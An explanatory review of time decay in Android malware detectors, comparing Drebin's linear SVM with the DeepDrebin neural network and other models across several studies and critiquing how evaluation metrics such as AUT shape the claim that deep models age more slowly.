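# Time decay in deep and shallow classifiers, and what is known about the hidden layers

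## What is time decay, and how is it measured in deep and shallow models?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Time decay is the fall in a fixed classifier's performance as new data become less like its training data. The cause is concept drift, a change over time in the data or in the relation between inputs and labels. Android malware detection is convenient for studying time decay and concept drift because apps change often and dated samples are available. Malware authors alter their programs to escape detection, and other developers alter theirs for ordinary reasons. The public archive AndroZoo holds more than 20 million dated apps, which researchers can use to simulate the passage of time.

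Different kinds of model can decay at different rates. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018; in print 2019) reported that a small neural network held up better over time than a linear model with the same inputs, and suggested that the network's hidden layers were the likely reason. Judging that claim requires understanding how the tests work and what the summary number averages over, because much of the later disagreement depends on these details.

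### From an app to a vector

The linear model in that comparison was Drebin, which Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) designed to be light enough to run on a phone. Drebin scans an app without running it and collects strings of text from its manifest and code. The strings from the manifest, a file that every Android app must include, list the hardware and permissions the app requests, the names of its components and the system messages it listens for. The strings from the code list network addresses, calls to sensitive operating-system functions (API calls) and the permissions those calls use.

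An app's vector has one position for each distinct string found anywhere in the collection, holding 1 if the app contains that string and 0 if it doesn't. Arp and colleagues' collection had roughly 545,000 distinct strings. The average app in the Drebin data has just 48 features, according to *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018), so nearly all positions are 0.

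This encoding doesn't record how often calls occur or in what order. If malware from 2016 contacts a server that first appeared that year, a model trained on apps from 2014 has no weight for the address, so the address doesn't affect its prediction. Feature selection discards more information. In *TESSERACT* (2024), a longer study with the same title as the 2019 one, Kan, McFadden and colleagues started from over two million strings and kept the 10,000 that mattered most to a linear model trained on 2014 data.

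### How the models decide

Drebin's classifier is a linear support vector machine, or SVM. It gives every feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features an app has. In the notation of *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (2018), the score is

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ is the app's vector, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. Training looks for the weights that separate malware from benign apps with the widest margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that permission to send text messages has a weight of 0.9, listening for the end of a reboot 0.4 and using the camera −0.3, and that $b$ is −0.7. An app with all these features scores 0.3, which is above zero, so it counts as malware. Without the text-message permission it scores −0.6 and passes. Anyone can read the reasons for a verdict off the weights, which is partly why Arp and colleagues chose this model.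 The price is that a feature always adds the same amount to the score, whatever else the app contains.

Decision trees don't have that restriction. A tree is a series of branching tests, such as whether the app requests permission to send text messages and, if so, whether it also reads the device's ID. Each branch ends in a verdict or a score. Single trees tend to be unreliable, so people combine many of them. A random forest builds each tree from a different random sample of the training apps, chooses each test from a random subset of the features, and averages the trees' results. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain. Both methods count as shallow models, like the SVM, because they have no learned hidden layer between the features and the verdict.

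DeepDrebin, the neural network in the comparison, takes the same vector as Drebin but puts two hidden layers in between:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h_1 + b_2), \qquad o = W_3 h_2 + b_3$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In Kan and colleagues' version, each hidden layer has 200 units, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ are lists of 200 numbers, and $o$ holds one score for malware and one for benign. Each number in $h_1$ is a weighted sum much like the SVM's, with negative values set to zero. Without ReLU, the layers would reduce to a single linear formula, and the network would be a linear classifier.

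The last step is a linear classifier that works on $h_2$, a latent representation of the app made up of 200 numbers, instead of on permissions and API calls. The suggestion that hidden layers protect against decay therefore means that these 200 numbers stay informative for longer than the raw features do. Checking this requires tools such as linear probes and attribution, because the network's weights, unlike Drebin's, can't be interpreted just by reading them.

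In much of this literature, a "deep" model is a network with only two hidden layers. With 10,000 input features, the network here has about two million adjustable parameters, compared with 10,001 for the SVM, but it is still much smaller than a modern language model.

### What drifts

$P(x)$ describes how common each kind of app is, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the chance that an app with vector $x$ has label $y$, malware or benign. Either can change over time.

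When $P(x)$ changes, the mix of apps changes, but the rule for telling the classes apart may still be right. Both classes contribute to this change. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) points out that attackers keep adjusting malware to evade detectors, while legitimate developers adopt new frameworks and abandon deprecated ones. A classifier can remain accurate if the rule it learned also holds for the new apps.

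A change in $P(y \mid x)$ is worse, because it makes the old rule wrong. Suppose most apps with a certain pair of permissions are malware in 2014, but by 2017 a popular kind of payment app needs the same pair. The correct label for those features has then changed from malware to benign.

A new malware family, meaning a new group of closely related malicious programs, is a particularly awkward change in the inputs because the training set contains no programs from that family. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, measure this with "family overlap", the percentage of malware in the test set whose family already existed in the training set. They compared two well-known Android datasets over the same years, 2014 to 2018. In one, new families steadily replaced old ones. In the other, they saw no clear trend, and all five detectors scored higher on it. The amount of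 drift a study finds therefore depends partly on how its apps were assembled.

New families don't explain all of the decay. *AndroTruth* (2025) tests two models that name an app's family, keeping the set of families the same before and after the split date. Both models still did much worse than under a random split. Known families evolve too, although limited training data may explain some of the loss.

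### Scoring a classifier

Take 1,000 apps, 100 of them malware. A detector flags 80 apps and is right about 60. Its precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malware, is 60/80 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of malware that it catches, is 60/100 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

Accuracy would be 94%, but a detector that never flags anything would get 90%, so researchers in this field report F1 for the malware class instead.

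F1 depends on the decision threshold, the score above which an app counts as malware. A higher threshold usually means fewer false alarms and more missed malware. Anyone deploying a detector has to fix the threshold in advance. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of Windows malware detectors. For most models, it sets the threshold so that 1% of benign programs trigger an alarm, then keeps that threshold for data collected years later.

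Unlike F1, ROC-AUC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious app gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two measures can differ greatly under drift. If the scores of all malicious apps fall below the threshold but stay above every benign score, ROC-AUC remains 1 while F1 drops to zero, because the detector catches nothing. Some of what looks like decay in F1 may therefore come from a misplaced threshold, which is much easier to fix than a model that can no longer tell the classes apart. ROC-AUC can also make a detector look better than it is, because a detector with a good value can still raise a very large number of false alarms when benign apps vastly outnumber malicious ones.

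### A fair test over time

Pendlebury and colleagues set out three rules for tests of this kind. The first, which they took from earlier work, is that all training data must precede all test data.

Ten-fold cross-validation, the standard evaluation method in machine learning, cannot show time decay because it ignores when each app appeared. One shuffles the data, splits them into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until every part has served as the test set. After shuffling, the training set contains apps from every month, and probably at least one member of every malware family, so the classifier is tested on malware closely related to samples it was trained on. A deployed detector does not have this advantage. On Pendlebury and colleagues' data, Drebin's F1 was 0.91 in cross-validation but 0.58 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next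 two years. Cross-validation is still useful for estimating in-distribution performance, meaning performance on data from the same period and sources as the training data.

The gap also appears in nonlinear models. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark with test data running to 2025, runs the same test on a linear SVM, two kinds of boosted trees and a neural network. All of them do well on data from the training period but decline sharply as the time between training and test data grows.

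The rule needs trustworthy dates, which is a practical weakness. Many studies date an app by a timestamp inside its code file, but Chow and colleagues note that attackers can easily edit this timestamp and that Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. They recommend using the date the app appeared in a market instead.

The second rule is that malware and benign apps must come from the same period. Otherwise a classifier can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by using API calls that didn't exist when the malware was written. Chow and colleagues found the same problem with app markets. Drebin reached an F1 of 0.90 when all the benign apps came from one source and all the malware from another, but the score fell to 0.08 when they swapped the sources in the test set, because Drebin had mostly learned where apps came from.

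The third rule is that the test set must contain a realistic share of malware, because precision depends on that share. Pendlebury and colleagues used 10% for Android, where estimates at the time ranged from 6% to about 19%. If the detector from the worked example is tested on 900 malicious apps and 100 benign ones, with the same error rates as before, its precision rises from 0.75 to above 0.99 and its F1 from 0.67 to 0.75. For the same reason, if the share of malware varies from month to month, F1 varies too, even for a classifier whose error rates are constant.

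### Area Under Time, and what it leaves out

A test that follows these rules produces a curve, usually one F1 score per month. To compare curves, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced Area Under Time, or AUT:

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{s_1}{2} + s_2 + \dots + s_{N-1} + \frac{s_N}{2}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test periods and $s_k$ is the score in period $k$. This is equivalent to averaging the scores for each pair of neighbouring months, then averaging those averages. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a detector that is perfect every month gets 1.

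AUT measures a model's average performance over time rather than how fast it declines, so models that decay at different rates can have the same AUT. A model whose F1 in three successive months is 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 has an AUT of 0.60, the mean of the averages for neighbouring months (0.70 and 0.50). A second model that scores 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55 has averages of 0.625 and 0.575, which also give an AUT of 0.60. But the first model loses 20 points a month, and the second loses only 5.

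A model with a higher AUT can also decay faster. A model that scores 0.90, 0.65 and 0.40 decays faster than either of the other two, but its AUT of 0.65 is higher than theirs because it started higher. It is probably the best choice of detector for those three months, but its AUT would be poor evidence that its features last longer.

AUT has other limits. It gives every month between the first and the last equal weight, however few apps the month has, and Chow and colleagues found a month with only 75 apps in one of their datasets. Ponte and colleagues therefore weight each period's F1 by its number of samples. AUT also varies with the training year. In the dataset where new families kept arriving, Drebin's AUT over the year after training ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 across training years. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend averaging over several splits.

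All of these repairs still measure the level of performance rather than its slope over time. Pendlebury and colleagues noticed this problem and mentioned the slope of the decay curve as a way to separate models with similar AUT. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) report the slope in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. They compute it between every pair of months and take the median, which limits the effect of any one unusual month. Over 30 months of Android data, DeepDrebin had a slightly higher average F1 than a random forest (38.5% against 37.8%), but its F1 fell faster, by 1.23 points a month against 0.82. The linear SVM had a lower average F1 than DeepDrebin and a faster decline. The models received new labels every month, so these results don't show how a classifier decays without updates, but they do show that a model with a higher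 average F1 can decline faster.

A slope alone would be no better, since a detector with an F1 of 0.10 every month has a slope of zero but is useless throughout. Still, a higher AUT does not by itself show slower decay, so a claim that one model ages better than another needs to include each model's starting score and rate of decline.

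## Where does the claim that deep models decay more slowly come from?

The claim comes from a 2019 paper that Pendlebury and colleagues wrote to show that malware researchers were overstating their results, with published F1 scores as high as 0.99. Most of the paper deals with faulty test designs, and its main examples are two well-known shallow detectors. Only a small part compares deep and shallow models. They added a neural network because its latent representation might capture the same inputs differently, which could affect how it decays, so they had the idea that hidden layers might matter before they had the result.

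### The 2019 comparison

Pendlebury and colleagues sampled 129,728 AndroZoo apps dated January 2014 to December 2016, of which 116,993 were benign and 12,735 malicious. They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus programs. An app counted as benign if no program flagged it and as malware if at least four did. They excluded apps flagged by one to three programs, about 13% of AndroZoo, which probably makes the task easier for every model. Malware made up 8% to 12% of each month's apps. They trained each model once, on the 2014 apps, and tested it on each month of 2015 and 2016.

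The shallow detectors were Drebin and MaMaDroid, which use different features. MaMaDroid traces which API methods call which others, summarises the calls as a Markov chain (a table of probabilities that one kind of call leads to another), and gives these probabilities to a random forest.

| Model | AUT of F1 | AUT of precision | AUT of recall | False alarms | Missed malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
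| Drebin | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 965 | 3,851 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 274 | 5,689 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 968 | 3,291 |

MaMaDroid's low score is not evidence about depth, because MaMaDroid differs from the network in both its features and its type of model, and either could be the cause. Pendlebury and colleagues blame the features, which they suspect capture relations between calls that soon go out of date. A random forest with Drebin's features might have done much better. Only Drebin and DeepDrebin share their inputs, so only the gap between their scores of 0.58 and 0.64 can be evidence about the effect of hidden layers.

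That gap comes almost entirely from malware that Drebin missed. The two models raised almost the same number of false alarms over two years, 965 and 968, but the network missed 560 fewer malicious apps. About 7,200 of the 71,988 test apps were malware, and Drebin caught roughly 47% of these, compared with 54% for the network. Lowering Drebin's threshold would have caught more malware but also raised its false alarms above the network's, so a badly placed threshold doesn't explain the gap.

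Drebin did better than the network in the first few months and worse later, so it lost more F1 over these two years. This reversal is the best evidence in the paper that deep models decay more slowly, better than the AUT figures people usually quote. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that someone who can't retrain might use Drebin first and then switch to the network.

This is still one comparison, with one training year and one AUT per model. Retraining a neural network from different random weights gives a somewhat different score, and the paper gives no range across repeated runs. The last three months also contain fewer apps than the others, because AndroZoo had collected fewer by then.

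The network may also have had too little training. It made ten passes through the training apps in batches of 1,000, so its weights were updated only about 580 times. *More Is Never Less* (2026) tries 19 combinations of settings for a network of the same shape and picks one with 40 passes and a learning rate (the size of each update) four times as high. The 2019 settings score 0.06 lower in F1 than these on the validation data. The 2019 comparison may therefore understate what such a network can do, though a network that fits its own period better won't necessarily decay more slowly.

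### Two tentative explanations

Pendlebury and colleagues think the network's advantage probably comes from the features its hidden layers learned. Suppose one hidden unit detects apps that secretly send text messages to premium-rate numbers, and it does this by adding up evidence from a dozen strings. If a new variant of the malware contacts a different server and replaces two API calls but keeps the other strings, the unit still activates and passes about the same value to the next layer.

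A linear SVM also adds up evidence, so the example doesn't explain why a network would do better. The network gains an advantage only if its units respond to combinations of features, such as a text-message permission that counts as suspicious only when the app also hides its icon, and if those combinations outlast the individual strings. The paper tests neither condition. Its only evidence for the explanation is the result being explained, since it doesn't measure the hidden layers and cites a general textbook on deep learning for the idea.

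The other suggestion is that Drebin relies too heavily on a few features. *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* had recently found that linear SVMs tend to do this, and Pendlebury and colleagues point out that those features, which work best on the training data, may become obsolete. If a model recognizes a malware family mainly by three strings and the developers replace all three, the score can drop below the threshold at once. If the model spread its weight over fifty features, the score would fall more gradually.

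Depth isn't needed to explain heavy reliance on a few features. A linear model that spread its weights more evenly would have the same protection against decay. Both suggestions could be partly right, but they lead to different practical advice. If uneven weights are the whole problem, replacing the SVM with a neural network is an unnecessarily complicated fix.

The paper presents these results cautiously. It calls for more in-depth evaluation of the reasons for them and says the authors are "not claiming that deep learning is always more robust" than traditional methods. It also notes that the network takes longer to train and is harder to explain. But the same passage calls the network the algorithm "most robust to time decay", and the later experiments on ways to delay decay leave it out because it had already proved more robust. Readers could easily have taken a general claim from this.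 The extended version, by several of the same authors, also introduces the earlier result as a sign that deep learning could be more robust than traditional machine learning.

### Two more years of apps

For the extended version, Kan and colleagues used 259,230 apps, of which 26,387 were malware, and continued the test to the end of 2018. They again trained on apps from 2014, which left 48 months for testing. They dropped MaMaDroid and focused on the two models with shared inputs. The extended version also has tests on Windows programs and PDF files, but those use only tree-based models, so they don't compare deep and shallow models.

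Drebin and the network started out about level, with cross-validation F1 of 0.85 and 0.84. Over the first 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.61 and the network 0.64. Over all 48 months, Drebin had 0.50 and the network 0.49, so the network's advantage in average performance had disappeared.

The 24-month result agrees with the 2019 finding but is probably not an independent replication of it. Subtracting the test apps from the total leaves 57,740 training apps in both studies. Because the source, sampling rules and training year are also the same, these are almost certainly the same apps. The first two years of testing therefore look like a rerun on the old data with different settings, and the new evidence comes from 2017 and 2018.

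The second run is still informative. The gap in AUT halved because Drebin, the shallow model, improved while the network hardly changed. Drebin's AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.61, and its false alarms fell from 965 to 596. The network was trained much more, since smaller batches meant about 9,000 weight adjustments instead of 580, though each was smaller. Its AUT was 0.64 both times, and it missed 3,292 malicious apps instead of 3,291.

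The errors behind the gap also changed. In 2019 the network made 557 fewer errors than Drebin in total, with almost no increase in false alarms. In the second run it missed 424 fewer malicious apps but raised 393 more false alarms, so it made only 31 fewer errors in total. This trade still raises F1, because catching a malicious app adds more to the score than a false alarm takes away. But much of the network's remaining advantage seems to come from flagging more apps rather than from better separating malicious apps from benign ones. Training on a larger share of malware alone raised Drebin's AUT to the level of the untuned network.

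In 2017 and 2018 the network produced more false alarms and more misses than Drebin. Subtracting the two-year error counts from the four-year ones gives 2,605 false alarms and 9,535 misses for Drebin, against 3,722 and 9,888 for the network. At these thresholds, Drebin does better however the two kinds of error are weighted.

### When each model leads

An average over four years can hide variation within that period, so Kan and colleagues also computed AUT over shorter windows. The table below gives their three-month figures with calendar dates. The last column is the network's AUT minus Drebin's.

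| Test period | Drebin | DeepDrebin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2015 | 0.75 | 0.72 | −0.03 |
| Apr–Jun 2015 | 0.74 | 0.70 | −0.04 |
| Jul–Sep 2015 | 0.74 | 0.69 | −0.05 |
| Oct–Dec 2015 | 0.62 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| Jan–Mar 2016 | 0.50 | 0.59 | +0.09 |
| Apr–Jun 2016 | 0.53 | 0.56 | +0.03 |
| Jul–Sep 2016 | 0.57 | 0.60 | +0.03 |
| Oct–Dec 2016 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Jan–Mar 2017 | 0.31 | 0.23 | −0.08 |
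| Apr–Jun 2017 | 0.33 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Jul–Sep 2017 | 0.46 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Oct–Dec 2017 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Jan–Mar 2018 | 0.40 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| Apr–Jun 2018 | 0.43 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| Jul–Sep 2018 | 0.55 | 0.52 | −0.03 |
| Oct–Dec 2018 | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The network leads in four of the sixteen quarters, all between October 2015 and September 2016. The two are level in two quarters, and Drebin leads in the other ten, usually by a small margin. The 2019 test happened to stop just before the network fell behind. Pendlebury and colleagues sensibly stopped at the end of 2016 because VirusTotal results for later apps were mostly missing at the time, but a test that ended nine months earlier or later would have produced noticeably different results.

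Which model decays faster also depends on the end date of the comparison. Between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, Drebin lost 25 points of F1 and the network lost 13. By the first quarter of 2017, Drebin had lost 44 points and the network 49. By the third quarter of 2018, both had lost 20. "Slower decay" fairly describes the network's first year or so, but over the whole period it is more accurate to say that the network's big drop came later and was larger.

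Both models recovered from their low point in early 2017. Neither had been updated, so the test apps must have changed. Perhaps more of the later malware resembled that of 2014, or AndroZoo's mix of sources shifted. *Transcending Transcend* (2020), which tests only Drebin on an almost identical sample from the same five years, attributes most of the decay to changes in the malware and relatively little to changes in benign apps. It attributes the collapse in the last three months to the small number of apps that AndroZoo had collected. If that is right, the final row of the table is weak evidence of decay.

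The AUT reported for the same classifier can vary by a few hundredths. *Transcending Transcend* reports a 48-month AUT for Drebin of 0.44 to 0.48, depending on how the 2014 apps were divided between training and a separate calibration step. Kan and colleagues give two values for the network's AUT over the first 24 months, 0.62 in the table of windows and 0.64 elsewhere, possibly from different training runs. With 0.62, the network's lead over Drebin shrinks to 0.01. Given this variation, a difference of 0.01 over four years is too small to count, and even 0.03 over two years is doubtful. The swings of 0.09 in early 2016 and 0.08 in early 2017 are harder to dismiss, but they go in opposite directions.

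### A second F1 score that favours Drebin

The extended version also contains a comparison in which the network does far worse. When both models are trained on data from 2014 and tested on data from 2015 to 2018, Drebin gets an F1 of 0.47 and the network gets 0.36. Kan and colleagues pooled the predictions from all four years and computed F1 once. AUT is close to an average of the monthly scores, so pooled F1 and AUT can differ even for the same predictions.

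To see why, it helps to write F1 in terms of counts, where TP is the malware caught, FP the false alarms and FN the malware missed:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector is tested over two months. The first month has 100 malicious apps, and the detector catches 80 with 20 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. The second has 400 malicious apps, and the detector catches 100 with 50 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.36. The average of the two monthly scores is 0.58. Pooling the months gives 180 caught, 70 false alarms and 320 missed, for an F1 of 0.48. The pooled score is lower because the second month has four times as much malware and so contributes more to the counts.

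Something similar happens in the real data. The last two years contain 129,502 of the 201,490 test apps, or 64%, but AUT gives them half of the total weight. Both models do worse in those years, so pooling lowers both scores. This accounts well for Drebin's fall from an AUT of 0.50 to a pooled F1 of 0.47.

Pooling explains only part of the network's fall from 0.49 to 0.36. The paper lists 4,711 false alarms and 13,180 misses for the network over the same four years. With about 20,600 malicious apps in the test set, these counts imply a pooled F1 of about 0.45, which leaves another 0.09 unexplained. Kan and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy, which might come from a different training run or different settings. Until someone reproduces the 0.36, it is a poor basis for arguing that the deep model is worse. The error counts suggest a much smaller difference, 0.47 against the network's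 0.45.

### Features picked by the shallow model

A more basic problem with the extended comparison is how Kan and colleagues chose its inputs. For both models, they kept the 10,000 features with the largest weights, positive or negative, in Drebin's SVM. They had a good practical reason to shorten the list, because with all two million features, the network's first hidden layer alone would have had more than 400 million weights.

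But this means the shallow model's weights determined which features the deep model received. A linear SVM gives a large weight to a feature that is useful in a simple sum. Suppose two permissions are each equally common in malware and benign apps, but malware tends to request both or neither, while benign apps tend to request exactly one. Neither permission helps a linear model, so both get weights near zero and are dropped from the list. A network with hidden layers could have used the pair to separate the classes very well. The example is extreme, but the network's advantage is supposed to come from this ability to combine features.

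Selecting features by the SVM's weights could also affect decay more directly. If Pendlebury and colleagues were right that an SVM relies on features that work well at first but later become less predictive, this selection gives the network those same features. Both models would then depend on them, and a difference in how fast the models decay would be harder to find.

The selection may not have hurt the network, though. Many of the two million strings are probably so rare that a large network could memorise them without learning anything useful, so removing them may have helped. Kan and colleagues ran both models with and without selection and found that performance over the four years remained largely consistent. This suggests that selection had little effect on the general level of the scores, but the models differ by only one to three points of AUT, so even a small effect on either could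 change which one comes out ahead.

The 2019 paper mentions no feature selection, so this objection applies only to the extended version. The gap was twice as large in 2019, and Drebin's score improved once the SVM had discarded most of its inputs, which suggests that feature selection helped narrow the gap. But the network's training settings also changed between the studies, and nobody has tested the two changes separately. One could rerun the comparison with features chosen in a way that favours neither model, for example by how many of the 2014 apps contain them.

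### The authors' revision

Kan and colleagues withdrew the general interpretation of their earlier result. They write that the network's greater robustness "does not hold consistently", and that it performs much like the traditional model over the full four years when neither is retrained. They leave the question of when DeepDrebin, or deep learning in general, does better to future work, and suggest using explanation methods to investigate why the better-performing model changes. Elsewhere in the paper they credit the network with greater resilience over four years, but that comparison includes models updated monthly, so it does not isolate how a fixed classifier ages.

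The revision does not explain why the network led from October 2015 to September 2016. Every AUT that compares the two models in these studies comes from training on apps from 2014. Hidden layers may therefore help most roughly one to two years after the training period, or the malware from that year may have happened to suit the network. Training the same two models on other years would help separate these possibilities, because the lead should shift with the training year if it depends on the time since training, but not if it depends on that year's malware.

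## Does the advantage appear in other malware data and other years?

Chow and colleagues trained Drebin and DeepDrebin on four different years, so their results can show whether DeepDrebin's lead depends on the training year. Temporal luck, the effect of the choice of training and test years, matters most when two models perform similarly, because each may score higher on some splits.

Their remedy is an averaged AUT. One trains a model on one year, computes its AUT over the next, moves both windows forward a year and repeats. With $k$ splits, the result is a mean and a standard deviation:

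$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{AUT}_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\mathrm{AUT}_i-\mu)^2}$$

With one-year windows, this measures how well a model performs in its first year of use. It includes no starting score and no results from later years, so it can't show how fast the model declines over several years.

The table gives the AUT for each split on two datasets. Transcendent has the same numbers of total and malicious apps as the data in Kan and colleagues' extended study. API Graph covers similar years, but nearly all its benign apps come from Google Play and most of its malware comes from another source, which probably makes the task easier.

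| Dataset | Trained on | Tested on | Drebin | DeepDrebin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcendent | 2014 | 2015 | 0.71 | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| Transcendent | 2015 | 2016 | 0.75 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
| Transcendent | 2016 | 2017 | 0.63 | 0.55 | −0.08 |
| Transcendent | 2017 | 2018 | 0.80 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| API Graph | 2014 | 2015 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| API Graph | 2015 | 2016 | 0.91 | 0.93 | +0.02 |
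| API Graph | 2016 | 2017 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| API Graph | 2017 | 2018 | 0.87 | 0.91 | +0.04 |

On Transcendent, Drebin averages 0.72 ± 0.06 and DeepDrebin 0.70 ± 0.10. On API Graph, DeepDrebin is ahead, with 0.90 ± 0.03 to Drebin's 0.88 ± 0.02. A hard test year lowers both models' scores, so the standard deviations are not margins of error for the gap between them. Comparing the models split by split is more informative, and DeepDrebin leads in four of the eight splits.

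In the extended study, the network trained on 2014 data led from October 2015 to September 2016. It is less likely that the malware of that time simply suited networks, because a network trained on 2015 data trailed by 0.01 in 2016. Hidden layers might still help most in the second year after training, but these one-year tests can't show that.

The network's worst result is for 2017, when it trailed Drebin by 0.08. The network trained on 2014 also trailed by 0.07 to 0.08 in the first half of 2017, so something about those apps seems to disadvantage the network whatever its training year. The cause may be a change in data collection rather than the evolution of malware. Researchers collected the Transcendent apps for 2014 to 2016 in mid-2017, and those for 2017 and 2018 in early 2019. The two models were level in the last quarter of 2016, and Drebin pulled ahead in the first quarter of 2017,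 the first quarter covered by the second collection.

The date when a dataset is collected can affect the results. Chow and colleagues redrew the dataset from AndroZoo as it stood at the original collection dates and in 2025. For 2017 and 2018, the 2025 versions contained more malware from already known families, so those years looked less unfamiliar. Some of the network's late losses in the extended study may therefore come from how the dataset was put together.

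### Other networks and newer apps

HCC is a network that also uses Drebin's features, but its training uses malware family names as well. An encoder learns to give apps from the same family similar latent representations, which a second network classifies. HCC had the best average on API Graph, 0.91 ± 0.01, but only equalled Drebin on Transcendent, at 0.72 ± 0.06. Drebin isn't trained on family names, so HCC's lead on API Graph may come from the extra labels rather than from depth. Another network, RAMDA, uses a subset of the same features and averaged only 0.73 on API Graph and 0.57 on Transcendent, far below Drebin on both.

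Chow and colleagues also assembled a newer dataset of 196,450 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, a tenth of them malware. Drebin averaged 0.43, DeepDrebin 0.44 and HCC 0.46. When the researchers redrew the sample, these averages changed by 0.01 or less, so HCC's small lead is probably real. But all three detectors did badly within a year of training, which matters more than a gap of 0.03 to anyone choosing between them.

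### Twelve years of apps in LAMDA

*LAMDA* follows fixed models for much longer. It has just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. The models are trained on the apps from 2013 and 2014, except those from the last month of each year, which provide the starting score. Later scores cover 2016–2017 and 2018–2025. The network has four hidden layers, the largest with 1,024 units, so it is deeper and wider than DeepDrebin. LightGBM and XGBoost are popular programs for gradient boosting.

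The figures below are percentages, averaged over five training runs and over the years in each period. The drop is the starting F1 minus the F1 for 2018–2025.

| Model | Starting F1 | F1 2016–17 | F1 2018–25 | Drop | ROC-AUC 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 97.2 | 56.6 | 47.6 | 49.6 | 84.0 |
| LightGBM | 97.5 | 59.5 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 78.0 |
| Linear SVM | 95.0 | 52.9 | 41.9 | 53.1 | 79.1 |
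| XGBoost | 97.1 | 55.8 | 42.8 | 54.3 | 76.9 |

As in 2019, the network loses less than the SVM and finishes ahead. This time it also starts ahead, and its lead grows from 2 points to nearly 6. But LightGBM, which has no hidden layers, matches the network at both the start and the end. The SVM may do worse partly because it can't combine features, as trees and networks can, but that can't be the full explanation either, because XGBoost also combines features and lost slightly more than the SVM.

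The network has a clearer lead in ROC-AUC than in F1. Its ROC-AUC fell from 99.5 to 84.0, while LightGBM's fell from 99.6 to 78.0 and the SVM's from 98.9 to 79.1. The network therefore ranks later apps better than its F1 suggests. At its original threshold, it missed 64% of the later malware but raised false alarms on only 1.1% of benign apps, so an operator could lower the threshold to catch more malware.

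At their original thresholds, the network and LightGBM had almost the same error rates on late data. LightGBM missed 64% of malware and raised false alarms on 1.3% of benign samples. The network's better ranking probably helps mostly at higher false-alarm rates, so an operator who has to stay near 1% might gain little from it.

### What the large standard deviations mean

The network's late F1 in *LAMDA* is 47.6 ± 25.3. The standard deviation covers differences between years as well as between training runs, so 22 to 73 is not the range to expect from retraining alone. The share of apps that are malware varies greatly between years, from about 45% in 2020 to 1.6% in 2024 and just 23 of 44,663 apps in 2025.

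With only 23 malicious apps in 2025, F1 for that year can hardly be high. A detector that caught all of them but also flagged 1% of the benign apps would raise about 446 false alarms and have an F1 of 0.09. The late average gives 2025 the same weight as 2020, which has more than 46,000 malicious apps. The late F1 scores therefore reflect both the ageing of the models and a change in the share of malware. All four models are tested on the same mix of malicious and benign apps, so one can still compare them, but the size of the drop does not measure decay alone.

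Judging whether a 6-point gap is reliable requires the difference between the two models in each year and each run. If the network beat the SVM by about 6 points every year, the gap would be reliable despite a standard deviation of 25. If it beat the SVM by 30 points in one year and lost in most others, the same average would be much weaker evidence of an advantage.

### More features, opposite result

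In the extended study, Drebin's own weights determined which features the network received. *LAMDA* uses a fairer rule that drops features whose values hardly vary. A feature that occurs in a fraction $p$ of the apps has variance $p(1-p)$, so a minimum of 0.001 removes features found in fewer than about one app in a thousand. The main results use this setting, which leaves 4,561 features. *LAMDA* also tests the same models with a stricter and a looser minimum.

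| Features | Network, start | Network, late | Drop | SVM, start | SVM, late | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 925 | 96.5 | 53.0 | 43.5 | 93.3 | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| 4,561 | 97.2 | 47.6 | 49.6 | 95.0 | 41.9 | 53.1 |
| 25,460 | 97.1 | 41.0 | 56.1 | 96.2 | 44.1 | 52.1 |

The network finishes almost 11 points ahead of the SVM with 925 features, but with 25,460 it finishes 3 points behind and declines more over time. The apps and models are the same, so whether the deep model lasts longer depends here on how many rare features it receives. Its late ROC-AUC also falls from 87.0 to 82.5 as features are added, although it remains the highest of the four models in every version.

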